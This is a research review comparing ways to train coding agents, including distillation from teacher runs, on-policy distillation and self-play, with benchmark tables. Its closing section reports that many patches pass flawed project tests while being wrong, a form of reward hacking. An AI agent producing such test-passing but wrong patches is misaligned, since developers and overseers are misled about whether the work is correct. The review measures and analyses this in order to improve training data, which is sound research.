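Self-generated trajectories start from situations the student itself encounters, which should help. But test filtering keeps only runs that pass, so the training set contains few situations in which the student gets stuck.

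### Teacher runs and self-generated runs in SWE-Gym

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, built 2,438 repair tasks from 11 Python projects, each with tests and a working environment. They collected 491 successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with an average of 19 turns, and fine-tuned three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct on them. The agents worked in OpenHands, software that gives a model a command line and a file editor and leaves the planning to it. The table shows results before and after training on SWE-bench Verified and on SWE-bench Lite, a subset of 300 easier problems:

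| Student | Lite | Verified | Verified runs stuck repeating an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1.0 → 10.0% | 1.8 → 10.6% | 39.6 → 21.0% |
| 14B | 2.7 → 12.7% | 4.0 → 16.4% | 32.1 → 21.3% |
| 32B | 3.0 → 15.3% | 7.0 → 20.6% | 29.4 → 23.8% |

They then had the fine-tuned 32B model attempt every task six times, which gave 868 successful runs. Training the original 32B model on these runs and the 491 teacher runs lowered its Lite score from 15.3% to 8.7% (46 tasks to 26), a drop that is unlikely to be due to chance.

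Pan and colleagues do not explain the loss. A teacher-trained version of the model wrote the 868 runs, and training restarted from the original model, so the runs were not strictly self-generated. They made up nearly two thirds of the mixture, and most of them probably came from the easiest tasks. Pan and colleagues describe a cap on successful runs per task only for their other experiment.

That experiment used MoatlessTools, software that leads the model through fixed stages and shortens the task. In each of two rounds, the model made 30 attempts at each of 230 easier tasks and trained on at most two successes per task. The 7B model went from 7.0% to 9.0% and then 10.0% on Lite. The 32B model went from 19.0% to 19.7%, a gain of two tasks, and stayed there in the second round. It improved much more at producing a change than at producing a correct one, as the share of its runs that changed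 no code fell from 24.3% to 9.7%.

The teacher-trained agents gained 9 to 12 points on Lite, while the self-trained agents gained no more than 3. The comparison is uneven because the self-trained agents used MoatlessTools, where the models started from much higher scores and had less to learn about planning.

### How much of the gain is learning to use the tools?

Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues had more success with self-generated runs in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They ran Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct ten times on each of 7,249 tasks and kept the 6,548 runs that passed the tests, about 9% of the total. One pass of SFT on these runs raised the model's score on SWE-bench Verified from 11.4% to 20.5%, and its score with ten attempts per task from 31.0% to 43.0%.

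Much of this gain probably came from learning the tool format. The agent software requires exactly one command per turn, inside a marked block. The original model often left out the marker or wrote several commands at once, so the software rejected those turns. Golubev and colleagues identify this as the model's main problem and chose the training partly to fix it. They also excluded from the loss every turn that had caused a formatting error. But they do not report how often such errors occurred before and after training, so we can't tell how much of the nine-point gain came from format and how much from skill.

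The researchers included a worked example of a successful run in the prompt during sampling, but left it out during training and later tests. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model learning to work without the example.

Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026), in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, provide better evidence about how much successful runs matter, although with a teacher's trajectories. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, which had scored 7.0% on SWE-bench Verified in earlier work with the same agent software:

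| Teacher runs in the training set | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| Both | 28.5% |
| Both, without training on harmful steps in the failed runs | 32.2% |

Training on failed runs gave about 90% of the gain that training on successful runs did. A failed run can still teach an agent how to write commands, search a project, edit a file and run tests. This suggests that a weak agent mostly learns the routine of the job, including the format.

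The last row of the table is relevant to compounding errors. Claude Sonnet 4 marked the harmful steps in the failed runs, and the student was not trained on those steps but still saw them in its context. The student could then learn what the teacher did after a mistake without learning to make the mistake. This method beat training on successful runs alone by 1.3 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), though it also used twice as many runs. Claude found only 28% of the steps that people had marked as harmful, so a better judge might increase the gain.

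Golubev and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, which raised the model's score from 20.5% to 39.0%, about twice the gain from SFT. They also found two ways in which data can stop being fully on-policy:

- Some developers drop runs that are too long for the model's context. Many of these are runs in which the agent repeats itself, so dropping them removes the penalty for looping, and loops can become more common.
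- A software update began to exclude improbable tokens during sampling. Scores rose at first, then fell after five to ten rounds of training, because the algorithm assumed that the runs came from the model's full distribution. Performance recovered when the researchers turned the exclusion off.

### A teacher that scores the student's own runs

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-OPD*, used it on software repair, as follows:

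1. The student attempts a task in a real project and runs its own commands.
2. The teacher reads the record and computes the probability of each token the student wrote, given everything before it. It takes no actions itself.
3. Training makes a token more probable if the teacher considers it likelier than the student does, and less probable in the opposite case.

For a token $y_t$ in the record, the training signal in the simplest version is

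$$A_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $q$ is the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.6 and the teacher gives it 0.1, $A_t$ is −1.79 and the token becomes less probable. Output from the tools serves only as context.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on about 5,000 tasks with Qwen3.6-27B as the teacher. They tested it on SWE-bench Verified, on SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and on a version with several programming languages:

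| Training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% |
| SFT on the teacher's runs | 54.8% | 34.5% | 40.5% |
| Teacher scores the chosen token | 61.7% | 37.9% | 45.2% |
| Teacher scores the student's 128 most probable tokens | 60.5% | 39.4% | 45.8% |

Training on the teacher's runs made the student worse on all three benchmarks, while training on the student's own runs, scored by the teacher, made it better. In the *daVinci-Agency* experiment, training on fixed trajectories also harmed an agent that was already capable.

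He and colleagues did not filter either kind of run. They expect that keeping only successful teacher runs would recover part of the loss. In Slinko and colleagues' experiment, removing the failed runs added 2.4 points. The same gain here would bring SFT to about 57% on Verified, still slightly below the untrained student, but this is only a rough guide because the two students are so different. The methods also differ in their training signal, not only in whose situations they cover. SFT gives the student one token to imitate at each position, while scoring also shows how strongly the teacher disagrees.

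### Current runs or initial runs?

He and colleagues also tested whether the runs have to come from the student as it currently is. In one version, the student made new attempts throughout training. In the other, the initial student made all the attempts beforehand and the teacher scored them once. Both versions used about 4,000 other tasks. Each cell gives the Verified, Pro and Multilingual scores, in percent:

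| Student and tokens scored | Before training | Current student's runs | Initial student's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, chosen token | 57.9 / 35.9 / 43.0 | 61.3 / 38.7 / 43.1 | 63.7 / 36.5 / 46.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 128 tokens | 57.9 / 35.9 / 43.0 | 61.6 / 38.4 / 44.3 | 60.2 / 38.0 / 45.3 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, chosen token | 59.9 / 35.8 / 41.6 | 60.4 / 37.1 / 45.0 | 60.4 / 37.5 / 44.6 |

Neither source was consistently better. Averages over the three benchmarks were equal for GLM-4.5-Air and differed by at most one point for Qwen. The choice of teacher mattered more. When trained on the initial student's runs, GLM-4.5-Air averaged two points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as its teacher than with GLM-5.2. Using the initial student's runs reduced computation by 59% for Qwen and 73% for GLM-4.5-Air.

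In the experiments on forgetting, by contrast, fresh samples protected models much better than a fixed set. This difference may arise because $A_t$ uses the student's current probability, so a token stops having an effect once the student agrees with the teacher, while SFT keeps raising the probability of the same tokens. He and colleagues also measured only software repair, so their fixed runs may have caused forgetting on other tasks. They averaged four test runs per model but report no repeated training runs, so small differences are unreliable.

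Scoring 128 tokens failed completely for GLM-4.5-Air. The model began to repeat itself while its training loss kept falling. He and colleagues suspect a flaw in the loss, which for the set $S$ of the student's most probable tokens is

$$\sum_{v \in S} \frac{p_\theta(v)}{\sum_{w \in S} p_\theta(w)} \log\frac{p_\theta(v)}{q(v)}$$

If the student assigns every token in $S$ the same probability as the teacher, the loss is zero. If the student's probabilities for these tokens then all fall by 10%, with the difference moving to tokens outside $S$, the loss falls to $\log 0.9$, or −0.11. Training can therefore lower the loss by shifting probability to tokens that the teacher never scored. He and colleagues did not test whether correcting this would have prevented the failure.

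### Self-play, demonstrations and a mixture

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied self-play in which one copy of a model plants bugs in real projects and another repairs them. A trial run showed why this can teach a model very little. The repairing copy made four attempts at each of 63 planted bugs. It failed every attempt on 47 and succeeded every time on three. GRPO trains a model by comparing its attempts at the same task, so the model could learn only from the 13 bugs with mixed results.

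A teacher solved 17 of the 47 failed tasks at least once in four attempts. SWE-growth uses such tasks in this way:

1. If the student fails all four attempts and the teacher succeeds at least twice, the student trains on the teacher's successful runs.
2. The student then tries again. Tasks on which it has mixed results, and on which the teacher does better, go into reinforcement learning.
3. The copy that plants bugs earns a reward for tasks that qualify for either use.

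The student was Qwen3-Coder-30B and the main teacher Qwen3.6-35B. TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, was not part of the training. The self-play scores are from the last of the main training rounds:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 11.0% |
| Teacher demonstrations only | 30.8% | 9.8% |
| Self-play only | 29.1% | 13.1% |
| Self-play with demonstrations | 29.9% | 14.7% |
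| SWE-growth | 31.7% | 17.2% |

Demonstrations scored higher than self-play on the kind of task the student had practised and lower on the other kind. This pattern fits a larger data-model shift, but the gap on SWE-bench Pro is small compared with the standard deviations of about one point between test runs. The demonstrations also came from over 6,500 examples in another data set, while self-play started from 101 real issues. The comparison between SWE-growth and ordinary self-play with demonstrations is better controlled, because their budgets were roughly equal.

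All of the self-play versions appear to have begun with some training on runs by Kimi K3, another strong model, so none was completely free of a teacher.

The teacher's demonstrations mattered most in the first round, when reinforcement learning without them reached 28.5% on SWE-bench Pro and 12.0% on TerminalBench, compared with 30.2% and 16.0% for the full method. In the second round it reached 31.4% and 16.5%, close to the full method's 31.7% and 17.2%. But by then the student had already learned from the first round's demonstrations.

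Liang and colleagues also tried Qwen3.5-9B, a teacher that was no better than the student overall. On 688 tasks, the trained student solved 208, compared with 195 for the original student and 192 for the teacher. The trained student solved 25 tasks that neither of the others did. Some of these could be luck, because a second run of the original student would also solve tasks that it missed the first time. The result still makes it plausible that a teacher can help through the particular tasks it solves, even if its average score is no higher.

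### Can tuned training on teacher runs do as well?

*Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) argues that many researchers have compared on-policy distillation with a weak version of SFT. The two methods need different learning rates, so a shared rate puts one at a disadvantage. In the paper's experiments, the learning rate alone changed the SFT score by up to 11.3 points. Keeping only successful teacher runs also helped SFT much more than on-policy distillation, which trains on the student's own runs.

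They repeated four published comparisons, known as Open-MOPD, SKD, TCOD and ReOPD, with separately tuned learning rates and successful teacher runs for SFT:

| Comparison | Published lead of on-policy distillation | Lead in the new comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Open-MOPD | 5.5 points | 0.5 points |
| SKD | 6.6 points | 2.8 points |
| TCOD | 34.3 points | 2.8 points |
| ReOPD | 6.0 points | 0.1 points |

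In three of the four studies, the researchers tuned the methods on the same benchmarks they used for the final scores, so the remaining gaps are approximate.

Their main experiment used separate data for tuning and covered four students with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. The teachers were copies of each student trained with reinforcement learning on particular skills. One set of three teachers specialised in multi-step tasks: household chores in a text game, online shopping and database queries. For the 8B student, SFT recovered 99.0% of the teachers' gains on these tasks, and on-policy distillation recovered 99.3%. SFT took 18 GPU-hours of training and on-policy distillation took 416, not counting the one-time compute for generating the teachers' runs. Compounding errors therefore did no visible harm, even though the tasks took many steps.

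The teachers' origin is probably an important condition. A copy of the student that has gone through reinforcement learning tends to stay close to the original, so its runs have a small data-model shift although another model wrote them. Xie and colleagues tested a larger shift by giving the 1.7B student teachers of 8B parameters. These are the results for the multi-step tasks:

| Teacher size and method | Share of the teachers' gains recovered | Change on other tasks |
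|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, SFT | 98.3% | −5.4 points |
| 1.7B, on-policy distillation | 96.8% | −2.1 points |
| 8B, SFT | 99.3% | −14.8 points |
| 8B, on-policy distillation | 73.3% | −3.3 points |

With the larger teachers, SFT taught the new skills better but caused much more forgetting. The first result does not fit the simplest version of the compounding-error argument, which implies that models trained on teachers' runs should do worse on the multi-step tasks themselves.

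None of these tasks involved repairing a software project, where runs are usually longer. The conflict with *SWE-OPD* is also smaller than it looks, because He and colleagues used a teacher three times the student's size and did not filter the teacher's runs. To settle the question for repair agents, they would need to add a version trained on successful teacher runs and tune that version's learning rate separately.

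### What if the tests for agents are wrong?

All the methods that filter or reward runs depend on the projects' tests. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked SWE-Gym's tests by sampling 300 passing patches, or proposed code changes, from reinforcement-learning runs. They found that 87 (29%) were wrong despite passing. They counted a patch as wrong only if two language models judged it wrong and a script showed that it broke something that had worked. Another 116 patches remained undecided, so the true share could be higher.

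Among patches from the untrained model, false positives made up between 19% and 36% of the passes at every level of difficulty, although the earlier arithmetic suggests they should be concentrated on hard problems. If the 29% rate also applied to the 868 runs that Pan and colleagues added to their training set, about 250 of those runs would contain a wrong patch. The teachers' runs probably included some wrong patches too.

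The tests also rejected many correct patches. Of 2,001 tasks, 55% had a test that rejected at least one reasonable fix. One issue asked for a warning about an outdated feature without specifying the wording, but the test required the exact sentence from the programmers' own fix. Tests that rejected reasonable fixes appeared in 74% of the tasks that the untrained model never solved, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. A task may therefore look too hard for the student only because its test is unfair.

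Tests like these could bias a comparison of data sources. The human fix always passes, because SWE-Gym accepted a task only if it did. A model that has memorized the fix also has an advantage. If a student model solves the problem differently, the tests may reject its correct solution and keep it out of the training set.

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with GRPO on different sets of 512 tasks, three times each. They tested it on 397 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and on a revised version of SWE-bench Pro:

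| Training tasks | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original | 60.2% | 53.5% |
| Original, without tasks the model never solved | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited, with extra tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Using audited tasks raised the scores by 2.4 and 2.7 points over the original set. The gain came mostly from replacing tasks that had unfair tests, since only 42 of the 512 audited tasks had a rewritten description. Dropping the tasks that the model never solved did not produce the same gain, because those tasks had rarely produced the mixed results that GRPO learns from.

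The extra tests caught about a quarter of the false positives but made no detectable difference to the scores. They covered only 143 of the 512 tasks, and the model barely improved at passing them. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so a model that had learned to write fewer wrong patches would not necessarily score higher.
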